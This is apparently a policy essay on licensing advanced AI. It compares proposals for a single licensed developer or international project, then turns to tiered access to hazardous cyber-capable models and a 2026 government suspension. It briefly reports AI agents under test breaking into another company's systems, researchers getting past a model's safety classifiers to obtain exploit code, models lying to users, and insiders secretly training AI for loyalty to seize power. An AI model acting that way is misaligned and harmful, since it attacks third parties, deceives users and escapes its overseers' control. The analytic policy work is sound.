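Bostrom expects governments to be tempted to seize a company that becomes enormously rich or vital to national security. He wants the United States to promise not to nationalise AGI Corp or impose punitive taxes on it, preferably in laws and treaties. The company could also put data centres and copies of its models abroad, where the US government could not easily take them.

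Foreign governments might hold cryptographic keys to the American data centres, which would stop working unless enough countries kept sending signals. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed signals from any four, at least six countries would have to stop sending signals to shut the data centres down.

These protections make it harder to enforce a licence. The Treasury could end the sealing lease if the company broke its terms, but a government that has promised never to take over AGI Corp has given up part of that threat. If American regulators halted a dangerous project for two years, investors might call it confiscation, and the company might carry on with the copies it kept abroad. A treaty would have to define the difference between regulating the company and expropriating it, and long contracts tend to leave such details open.

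Widespread shareholding has a similar drawback. Bostrom hopes that politicians and wealthy people who own shares will defend the company's independence. Members of Parliament who owned East India Company stock defended that company, which made it harder to control.

He also argues that his plan would be fairer than nationalisation, using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is roughly 0.90 to 0.92. If Americans owned an AGI project equally and nobody else had a stake, it would be about 0.96, because 4.2% of the world's population would own everything. This argument is stronger for profit than for control, because control depends on which shares carry votes.

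### Selling the best chips to one project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes developing advanced AI in one joint project without banning other projects. The United States, its allies and leading AI companies would form a partnership, order the next generation of chips in advance and train a model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would do the same with each new generation of chips. Eventually, chip makers would sell their most advanced chips first, or exclusively, to the partnership for a fixed period. Other companies could join the partnership, train smaller models or build on its work.

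The previous sections described how suppliers could help to enforce a licence. In this plan there would be no licence, and suppliers would instead refuse to sell to rivals. This would raise a rival's costs without making its work illegal. Suppose each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last for the same price and electricity, and the partnership has sole use of each new generation for two years. A rival could keep up by running twice as many older chips at about twice the cost, which a very rich company might be willing to pay.

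The partnership could offer its finished models through a central online service, or send copies to licensed organisations in each member country to serve local users. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. Inspectors would have to check that nobody copied the models or retrained them for dangerous uses.

He ranks a private project, a national project and an allied one on seven qualities. He puts the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resisting misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, offered as a contribution to a debate. The American government would probably make the final decisions and only consult its allies, which weakens the claim that many partners would prevent misuse. He acknowledges that one of his models for the partnership,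 the F-35 fighter programme, is notorious for delays and overspending.

The plan also assumes that better AI will keep requiring much more computing power. Belfield estimated that a leading model in 2030 might need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. Training methods that need less computing power would weaken this plan and other controls on suppliers.

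### Licensing only the first stage of training

In pre-training, the first stage of building a model, the model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Later training makes it useful for particular tasks. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson suggest a project that would do only pre-training and safety testing. Private companies would adapt the project's models and sell access to them. Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, published their study, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, in 2024.

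A fuller version, proposed in the online discussion of the study, would have more than five such companies and would ban the project from all other activities, including political lobbying. Only the project could increase the computing power used for pre-training, so no Western rival could race to outdo it on that. Like the University of Mississippi with its cannabis, the project would be allowed to operate but not to choose its users.

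Competition among the companies that sell to the public would not by itself prevent monopoly prices. Like the sole supplier in the earlier example, the pre-training project could collect the whole monopoly profit unless its licence set the price of its models.

The boundary between stages is also hard to enforce. Since late 2024, developers have put much more computing power into later training, especially by having models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. A company might therefore turn a model that passed the project's safety tests into one that would have failed them. The project would still have the most capable models before anyone else, and it would be free to train some of them to help with AI research, so it could build the kind of private lead that worries Cotra.

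### An international project with a hired developer

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a project run by several governments in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter because they are part of the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, which might make China more willing to join later.

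The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies would otherwise attempt. Member countries would need the project's permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Nonmembers that respected the same limit would receive some of the profits and limited access to the project's models. The project would cut off nonmembers that did not respect the limit from trade in AI.

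The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries that respected the limit and sell the remaining 23% in stages. Only countries could vote, so the United States could decide most questions alone. Important decisions, such as which company to hire or when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

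That second condition is the main limit on the United States. If only the founders were voting, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, enough to pass the two-thirds mark alone, but it would still need five other founders to agree. The draft treaty that MacAskill attaches to his plan omits this condition, so the United States might be able to make even the most important decisions by itself until other countries bought enough shares.

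He adds physical safeguards in case the United States broke its word. Half the computing power would be outside the country, every founder's leaders could shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model. These measures would give the other members some power even if they lost every vote. They would also let any one of nine governments halt the project in an unrelated quarrel.

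| Plan | Who could train the most advanced models | What would hold back rivals | Who would choose the users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Corp, strictest version | AGI Corp | A ban on unlicensed projects, mergers and limits on chips | AGI Corp, within government rules |
| Allied partnership | The partnership | Priority or sole access to the newest chips | The partnership or licensed bodies in each country |
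| Pre-training project | One project, for the first stage only | A ban on larger pre-training elsewhere | Competing private companies |
| International project | One or more hired companies | A limit on training that members accept by treaty | Member governments |

### Comsat and Intelsat

MacAskill based his plan on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He and Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1960 the telephone company AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, told regulators it wanted to build its own satellite system. AT&T could probably have built one faster than anyone else, but it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, where the US government was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. Officials also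 disliked the idea of an AT&T monopoly.

In 1962 Congress set up a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. Communications companies such as AT&T could hold half its shares, and the public held the rest. Each group had six directors, and the president appointed three more. When the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964, Comsat became its manager and hired other companies to develop the satellites.

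The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept it above half. Important decisions needed another 12.5%, so the United States had to win over at least some European members. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

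Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969. New agreements that took effect in 1973 ended Comsat's privileged position. They capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat by 1979. Intelsat then faced competition from national and regional satellites, and later from fibre-optic cables. Its members privatised it in 2001.

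The case is good evidence that a government can create a new licensee instead of choosing the leading company, and that allies will accept unequal votes to get started. It offers little evidence about how a licensee would handle hazards, because Comsat never had to decide whether to hold back a profitable product that endangered outsiders. The United States accepted that it would lose control later because it cared most about the early decisions. MacAskill and Hadshar recognise that the United States might refuse such a bargain if it expected its lead in AI to grow. It might also become strong enough to ignore a promise to renegotiate.

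### One project or several

Hadshar and Davidson studied how racing, power and the security of the models would change if Western countries had a single AGI project.

If the West had only one advanced AI project, that project could fix a safety problem without a Western competitor overtaking it. This advantage may be modest, because a government could also slow down several companies by regulating them, and teams within a single project might still compete. Rival companies also have reasons to expose one another's mistakes and to offer customers safer systems.

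The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Combining all the West's chips could lengthen its lead, which would make it easier to pause later. But China might combine its own chips in response, and bureaucracy might slow the single project. A government that had created the project to beat China could also find it politically difficult to stop.

In the race model described earlier, a merger could fail to reduce the risk of disaster. Four teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 50% chance of disaster. If the Western teams merged, leaving one American and one Chinese team, but each now considered the other's victory no better than a disaster, the chance would still be 50%. Real companies also differ from the teams in the model, because several can make money at once and a company that falls behind can still cause a disaster.

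Hadshar and Davidson worry most about the power a single project could gain. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice wrongdoing in it. With no competitor selling similar systems, the project could keep its best ones for itself, leaving everyone else with less powerful AI than they would have in a competitive market. It would probably also work very closely with the government. A small group inside might secretly train the AI to be loyal to them and use it to seize power. The project could have rules against all this, but politicians can change rules more easily than they can create a competitor.

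Security depends partly on protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the government. It would also be a more tempting target, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several companies combined. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project's weights to be harder to steal, but they also expect China to put more effort into stealing them.

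They think a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they are very uncertain about this. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, so someone who thinks that risk is much higher could accept the rest of their analysis and still prefer one project. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement is larger than the difference between the arrangements.

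### One bad project or one good one

In the online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a critic compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are AI systems that do what people want, others are dangerous, and each extra project draws another ball. The critic thinks it is easier to destroy than to defend, so one dangerous system could ruin everyone even if safe ones already existed.

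Another participant replied that one responsible project might save everyone if it found a reliable way to make AI safe, or produced convincing evidence that current methods are dangerous, and others then followed.

Having more projects greatly strengthens one argument and greatly weakens the other. Suppose each project has an independent 40% chance of producing a safe system.

| | Chance of a good outcome with one project | With five projects |
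|---|---|---|
| One safe system protects everyone | 40% | 92% |
| One dangerous system ruins everyone | 40% | 1% |

The participant who defended several projects thinks the optimistic case fits the next few years, but that the pessimistic one could apply once AI can design weapons that threaten the whole world. The critic doubts that companies will share valuable safety methods with competitors. Companies later released models that sometimes lied to their users, who kept using them, and both participants lost some confidence that customers would reward safety. The defender came to think that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

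The critic made a similar argument about theft, using made-up numbers to illustrate it. A thief might have a 50% chance of stealing the model if there is only one project. If there are three projects with separate defences, and the thief's chance against each falls to 33%, the chance of at least one theft is 70%. The chance against each would have to fall below about 21% for three projects to be safer than one.

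### Could a government keep rivals out?

A ban on unlicensed development is easiest to enforce against large domestic companies. It is much less useful against open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. No government can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which an American licensing law would not bind.

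In late 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. That December, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates are for an industry with several competing leaders, and the gap might grow if only one company could train the most advanced models. Rivals learn a good deal from the products a leader sells, so they would find it harder to copy a licensee that kept its best system private.

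On those figures, however, a licence would provide little extra time for safety work. If the licensee needed a year to make a new system safe and an unlicensed model would match that system in six months, the danger would appear elsewhere before the licensee had finished. The licence would help more if most of the safety work took only a few months, or if the licensee could use its own system to build defences before others caught up.

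Bostrom suggests that the United States could press other countries to ban competing projects and use its influence over chip supplies against those that refused. He considers it a remote possibility that China would close its own projects in favour of a joint one. MacAskill proposes giving countries a share of the profits in return for staying below the limit on training, much as the fur seal treaty gave Canada and Japan a share of the skins. But a country that gave up its own AGI project might be trusting its rivals with its security, a greater risk than the loss of income from giving up seal hunting at sea.

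### Could it choose the right company?

A government that had licensed only the leading AI company in the recent past would soon have had reason to regret its choice. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Between March 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each held first place at some point. The votes reflect what users like as well as what models can do, so they measure capability imperfectly. Still, which company received a twenty-year licence, or even a two-year one, would probably have depended heavily on the month in which the government granted it.

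The most capable company may not be the most careful, and auctioning the licence could make a careless winner more likely. Suppose five equally capable companies bid, and each estimates how much it would have to spend on safety. The company that most underestimates this cost will expect the largest profit and can offer the most money, so the government would license the company least likely to see the danger.

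Bostrom's mergers would avoid the choice by combining the competitors, but the government would have no experienced company left to replace AGI Corp. MacAskill's project would be in a stronger position because it would own the models and could hire another company to develop them, as long as one still employed people who knew how to train such large systems. The project could preserve this skill by always hiring two companies, though they would duplicate some work and might become rivals to some degree.

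### Would one company avoid accidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A single developer caused the incident, and giving that developer an exclusive licence would not have prevented it. A rule about how companies isolate AI systems during tests might have prevented it, however many companies the rule covered.

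A single project would leave fewer places where such a thing might happen. But as with any sole licensee, this helps little if the project takes on all the work that several companies had been doing. MacAskill wants his project to do much larger training runs than companies would attempt on their own, so each run could create a more dangerous system than any that exists today. He accepts this because he expects the project's lead to give it time to stop and check its work.

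Relying on one developer also means its mistakes spread further. Belfield warns that a single approach to pre-training could have unintended consequences. If every hospital, bank and power company used a version of the same model, one undetected flaw could affect all of them at once. Outside researchers would also have no independently trained model of similar ability to compare with the developer's.

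### Is advanced AI a natural monopoly?

Some people think a single developer will emerge whether or not a government licenses one. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but copying it costs very little, so one company could serve everyone more cheaply than two. The law professor Tejas Narechania argued in 2022 that some uses of machine learning are natural monopolies for this reason, and because a company with more users collects more data to improve its product. If a single developer does emerge, governments might regulate it as they do water companies.

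Hadshar and Davidson reply that high costs lead to fewer developers but not necessarily to one. Suppose it costs £10 billion to train a model and customers will pay £25 billion in total. Two companies could split the revenue and each make a profit of £2.5 billion, so the market would not produce a single developer, even though one company could do for £10 billion what the two spend £20 billion on. If competition cut total revenue to £18 billion, each would lose £1 billion, and one would probably give up.

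Competition may also be worth its extra cost if it leads to better ideas. Hadshar and Davidson point out that antitrust law would hinder a monopoly, and that a government worried about national security could contract with several companies, as it does for weapons. They are more concerned that one company could automate AI research and get far ahead of the others. To prevent this, a government could require the leader to sell access to its models cheaply, or to sell competitors the weights of somewhat older models.

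Costs alone are therefore a poor reason to grant an exclusive licence in advance. A government can regulate a monopoly if the industry shrinks to one company, whereas a licence granted early may create a monopoly that the market would have avoided.

### What American law would allow

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined rules that would require developers to get approval before they train or release advanced models. They think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The law is unsettled. In the 1990s, the researcher Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence to share his encryption software. A district court agreed that the rule restricted his speech, but the case set no binding precedent.

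Even if the First Amendment applies, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept an approval system with fair procedures. Keeping AI research secret would be harder to defend, because the government would have to prove that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They also conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, because under the major questions doctrine, courts do not let an agency claim powers of great economic or political importance unless Congress has clearly granted them. The usual process for writing detailed rules might then be too slow for AI.

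Any developer could apply under an open licensing system, whereas an exclusive licence would turn away even the safest competitor. American courts have allowed such exclusion in the past. In 1869 Louisiana gave one company the sole right to run slaughterhouses in and around New Orleans for 25 years, partly because waste from the existing ones was polluting the city. Other butchers sued, and in the *Slaughter-House Cases* of 1873 the Supreme Court upheld the monopoly by five votes to four. But the company had to let any butcher use its buildings for a fixed fee, and the monopoly did not restrict speech, as an AI licence might. An AI licence that gave excluded developers no comparable access would probably be harder to defend.

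Antitrust law is a separate obstacle because it forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement between companies to slow down could do that. Bostrom's suggestion that the government waive enforcement would not be enough for AGI Corp or for such an agreement, because states and private companies can also bring antitrust cases. There are already requests for an exemption and a lawsuit over a coordinated slowdown. The Defense Production Act offers a narrower route by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence.

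Congress could write an antitrust exemption that covered only safety measures, such as sharing reports of dangerous behaviour or pausing until all the leading developers had passed the same test. This might provide the main benefit of a single developer, the freedom to slow down without losing to a competitor, while leaving several companies in business. The exemption would need a time limit and close supervision, because companies could use talks about safety to fix prices or keep out newcomers.

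### Where policy stands in December 2026

No government is known to have proposed giving one company the sole right to develop advanced AI. In the United States, several companies still compete and largely police themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the accord, which no court can enforce, the companies promised internal controls and outside audits. An oversight committee is due by 31 January 2027. Trump described the accord as an agreement to "self-police", the Associated Press reported.

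California's main law on advanced AI, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to every developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and all must report serious safety incidents. The law does not limit how many companies may develop such models.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing before release. This would be ordinary licensing, open to any company whose systems passed. The bill would also have the department give Congress options for controlling AI that surpasses human abilities. The most drastic option listed in the bill is nationalisation.

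## Licensing who may use a hazardous model

A licence to build an AI model lets a firm train it, while a licence to use the model lets a customer run it, perhaps with some functions switched off. Several companies now build advanced AI, and each can decide alone who may use its model if it keeps the model on computers it controls.

Developers now often use tiered access, which means enabling different capabilities of the same AI model for different users, according to who they are and what they need. For example, a model might explain a software flaw to anyone but write an attack that exploits it only for a vetted security team. A close precedent for a single gatekeeper is US cannabis research, where scientists had one legal supplier for half a century.

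### The only legal source of research cannabis

In 1968, the US government began paying the University of Mississippi to grow cannabis for research. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 requires growers to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which decides who qualifies. The Act requires the DEA to limit the number of producers to those that can provide an adequate supply "under adequately competitive conditions", but it does not name a sole grower. The university had a monopoly because it kept winning the supply contract from the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), and the DEA registered nobody else to grow cannabis for researchers.

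The DEA also relied on a treaty, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961. Under the treaty, a country that allows cannabis growing must have a government agency that licenses the growers and buys their crops. In the DEA's view, NIDA's contract with one university met that requirement, and a private grower selling to researchers would not.

Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, applied in 2001 to become a second grower. His backers wanted to turn cannabis into a prescription medicine. A drug company normally has to run its final trials on the product it intends to sell, but NIDA supplied its crop only for research. In 2007, an administrative law judge recommended that the DEA approve Craker's application. The agency's acting head, Michele Leonhart, refused it in January 2009. She found that the existing supply was adequate and that there was enough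 competition, because other growers could bid for NIDA's contract. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013.

The supply may have been large enough, but it differed a good deal from what people were using. *Compromised External Validity* (Vergara, Bidwell and colleagues, 2017) compared the varieties listed on NIDA's website with 2,980 samples that a commercial laboratory had tested in four American cities. THC, the main intoxicating compound, averaged 5.15% in NIDA's cannabis and 19.04% in Seattle's, the strongest of the four. NIDA's THC levels were 27% to 35% of those in the state markets. Its cannabis also had 11 to 23 times as much cannabinol, which forms as THC breaks down, so some of it may have been old or badly stored.

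The two sets of figures came from different laboratories using different methods, and the commercial samples were not randomly selected. These problems could explain part of the gap, but probably not a roughly threefold difference in strength. The gap was wider for older research because the varieties NIDA supplied before 2012 were even weaker. NIDA also offered no edible products as of May 2016, when shops in Colorado alone were selling about 650,000 a month.

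Genetic studies support the same conclusion, but with less evidence. *Genomic Evidence That Governmentally Produced Cannabis sativa Poorly Represents Genetic Variation* (Vergara, Huscher and colleagues, 2021) found that two NIDA varieties differed from those on general sale. *Comparative Genetic Structure of Cannabis sativa* found that two NIDA samples came from one strain or two very closely related ones. According to that paper, the university did not tell researchers which strain it was sending.

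Federal agencies decided which researchers received cannabis, but the university's crop limited what those researchers could learn. A trial of a 5% product may miss the harms and benefits of a 19% one. The restriction also protected the public less as states legalised the drug. From 2014, shops in Seattle could sell adults stronger cannabis than scientists could lawfully study.

The DEA announced in 2016 that it would register more growers, then left their applications undecided for years, until one applicant sued. It adopted new rules in December 2020 and approved the first additional growers in 2021. Under these rules, the DEA buys each harvest and sells it to researchers. The treaty that the DEA had used to defend a single grower could therefore allow several, as long as one agency controlled the sales. Researchers could now look for a grower with the variety they needed. They still could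 not study most of what the shops sold, because the shops' suppliers had no federal registration.

### From fifty partners to paired models

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it kept the model from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws that let attackers break into computer systems. Anthropic instead chose nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, for Project Glasswing. It later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The company looked for organisations where an attack would do the most damage. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

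On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model under two names. It offered Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers (separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests). If a classifier flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was notified. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model without the safeguards against hacking, and only the Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic planned a separate scheme to let some biologists use the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards.

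Anthropic repeated this pairing with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from the software directory TrustList, dates the next pair to 9 November and lists both models at the same price.

Pairing has a clear advantage over keeping the whole model private. An accountant or a novelist gets nearly all of its ability, and the restrictions apply only to the few subjects where misuse could be disastrous. But they also hinder honest people who work in those subjects. Anthropic admitted that it had set the classifiers so that they would catch some harmless requests, and that for now Fable would pass most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model. Rather like the cannabis researchers, a biologist without special access had to use a weaker product than the one that existed, although Fable at least notified users when this happened.

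### Applying to use Mythos

By December 2026, security workers could apply for Mythos instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, each covering the company's most capable models.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, checking whether a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
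| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised attempts to break into a system, and building the tools to do it | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software | 25 | None |

An individual applicant proves who they are with an official photo ID and perhaps a live phone photo. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. Organisations must also confirm that they take certain precautions, such as secure logins and, for the two higher tiers, background checks on staff.

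A firm that tests other companies' security can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. Anthropic decides on applications for the lower two tiers itself and reviews every application for the highest tier with the US government.

Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A company that wants to use the model for its customers needs separate permission for each service. Usually, the company's staff run the model and give the customer a finished report or repair, and the customer doesn't type requests or see the model's raw answers.

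Anthropic forbids some uses at every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. It normally keeps records of what participants do so its staff can examine activity that automated systems flag, although some organisations are exempt from data retention. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies.

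Anthropic's rules do not mention an appeal to anyone outside the company. A rejected applicant may apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Craker, by contrast, had a public hearing, written reasons from the DEA and a review by a federal court, but he waited twelve years and lost. Most security workers would probably prefer Anthropic's quick answer, unless they were refused and thought the refusal unfair.

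Applicants have some idea of the grounds for refusal. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic listed the nature of an organisation's work, whether Anthropic could confirm the organisation's identity, and the risk that a government would force the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic also said it would be more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Export officials usually make this kind of judgement about foreign governments and armed forces. Glasswing's original members skipped this review because Anthropic moved them straight to the highest tier.

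### OpenAI's approved security firms

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, relies more on intermediaries. In August 2026, OpenAI gave security companies two levels of access to its models, which they use to protect their own customers. Daybreak Blue includes GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, for defensive work such as finding flaws and checking repairs. Daybreak Red includes GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, OpenAI designed that model to refuse fewer dangerous requests. It can look for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and combine several flaws into one attack.

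Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) reports 16 named partners, including IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and the accounting firms EY, KPMG and PwC. Their customers never receive the models. The safeguards can include identity checks, monitoring and limits on which systems the partner may attack, but no fixed set applies to every job. A customer has to check its contract to see which ones apply.

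While expanding Daybreak, OpenAI slowed work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra was able to attack well-defended targets by itself. It began releasing Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to offer less restrictive safeguards through Daybreak. This approach was much like Anthropic's, with one model on general sale and its most dangerous functions limited to a shorter list of customers.

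Security firms are practical intermediaries because they already know their customers' systems, and because OpenAI can watch a few dozen partners more closely than thousands of small businesses. But the public then depends on the decisions of private companies. OpenAI decides which firms may use the model, and each firm decides which customers to serve and what to charge them.

### An exclusive licence that served commerce

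An earlier exclusive licence for an AI model had little to do with safety. In September 2020, Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, announced that it had exclusively licensed GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model. Only Microsoft could build the underlying model into products, while everyone else could send text to GPT-3 through OpenAI's online service and receive a reply.

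OpenAI screened the users of that service, partly to prevent misuse. The exclusive licence instead governed who could make money from the model's inner workings. No public authority granted the licence or attached duties to it. Excluding Google or Amazon from the code did not make GPT-3 any less useful to a spammer with an ordinary account.

The licence lost most of its importance as newer models appeared. OpenAI removed the waiting list for its service in November 2021, and in May 2022 Meta offered researchers a model of similar size. OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024. By then, Microsoft had built their successors into products such as GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, and had new agreements covering later models. When OpenAI launched Astra in 2026, it announced that customers could use the model through Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's.

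Exclusive rights to one model can become nearly worthless in a few years, even if no one revokes them. A safety restriction can lose its effect in the same way, because a dangerous ability that only one company's model has today may later be common in cheap models.

### A voluntary review

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine their most powerful models before release. *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) stresses that taking part is voluntary. The order does not create a licence, so a developer that declines can still sell its model.

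The timing of the review matters because developers now release dangerous models in stages. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, explains that the government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other "trusted partners", who use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A review required only before public launch would have missed Mythos Preview, which went only to partners.

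An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days for review, while some in the industry wanted 14. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled hours beforehand. Buntz reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had telephoned Trump to argue that the longer review would slow American companies in their competition with China. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that the review would have delayed. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

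Thirty days is enough to try many attacks on a model's safeguards, but probably not to fix the flaws a new model finds in other people's software. The order provides for a clearinghouse where government bodies can share information about vulnerabilities, which may help with those fixes.

### Why Fable 5 went offline

Ten days after signing the order, the government used a much blunter power. On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off everybody.

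The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right instructions, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power and also develops its own models.

Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models could find them too. The company later reported that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the suspension kept very little from attackers. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result.

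Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. The government let over 100 American companies and agencies resume using Mythos on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and users worldwide regained access the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as an uneasy truce, in which Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models.

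The voluntary review had little chance to prevent this because Fable went on sale a week after Trump signed the order, too soon for a full 30-day review under it. But Anthropic says that American and British officials had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Testing did not settle what should happen when somebody found a weakness afterwards, and no law defined how serious a weakness had to be to justify a recall. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and asked for a process set out in law.

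Export controls were badly suited to the problem because they sort people by nationality, and an American criminal is as dangerous as a foreign one. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos kept the older Mythos Preview throughout, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. ENISA protects hospitals and power stations, which makes it about as safe a customer as Anthropic could have.

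### How much a head start is worth

The main argument for restricting a model such as Mythos is that defenders can use it before attackers get anything as good. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* reports that early Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, by Anthropic's count. If Anthropic had published the model in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws that same day.

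Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Suppose defenders find 10,000 flaws on the first day and repair 5% of those remaining each week. After 17 weeks, or about four months, 10,000 × 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 4,200 are still open, and after 35 weeks about 1,700 are. Freely available models have recently been only a few months behind the best ones, so attackers might get a similarly capable model while a large share of the flaws remain.

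If defenders repaired 10% a week instead, they would cut the number to about 1,700 in 17 weeks. Doubling the speed of repair helps about as much as doubling the head start. This is a reason for the developers to spend on defence as well as restrict access. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain in their spare time.

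Restriction may also prevent misuse by people who would never have obtained the model otherwise. A criminal without an approved account has to get past Fable's safeguards. By the time Fable launched, outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a technique that unlocked everything, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thinks perfect safeguards are probably impossible and aims to make an attack so slow and expensive that it can catch the attacker before the attack succeeds.

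Approved accounts are another weak point. If 200 organisations have access and each has an independent 0.5% chance of losing an account to a thief in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A thief with a stolen account can do less than one with a copy of the model, because the developer may notice and shut the account down. The risk of theft is a good reason for the stricter login rules and limits on users in the higher tiers. But every new group of defenders adds accounts to steal, so a developer that protects more people must accept some extra risk.

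### Whom the gatekeeper protects

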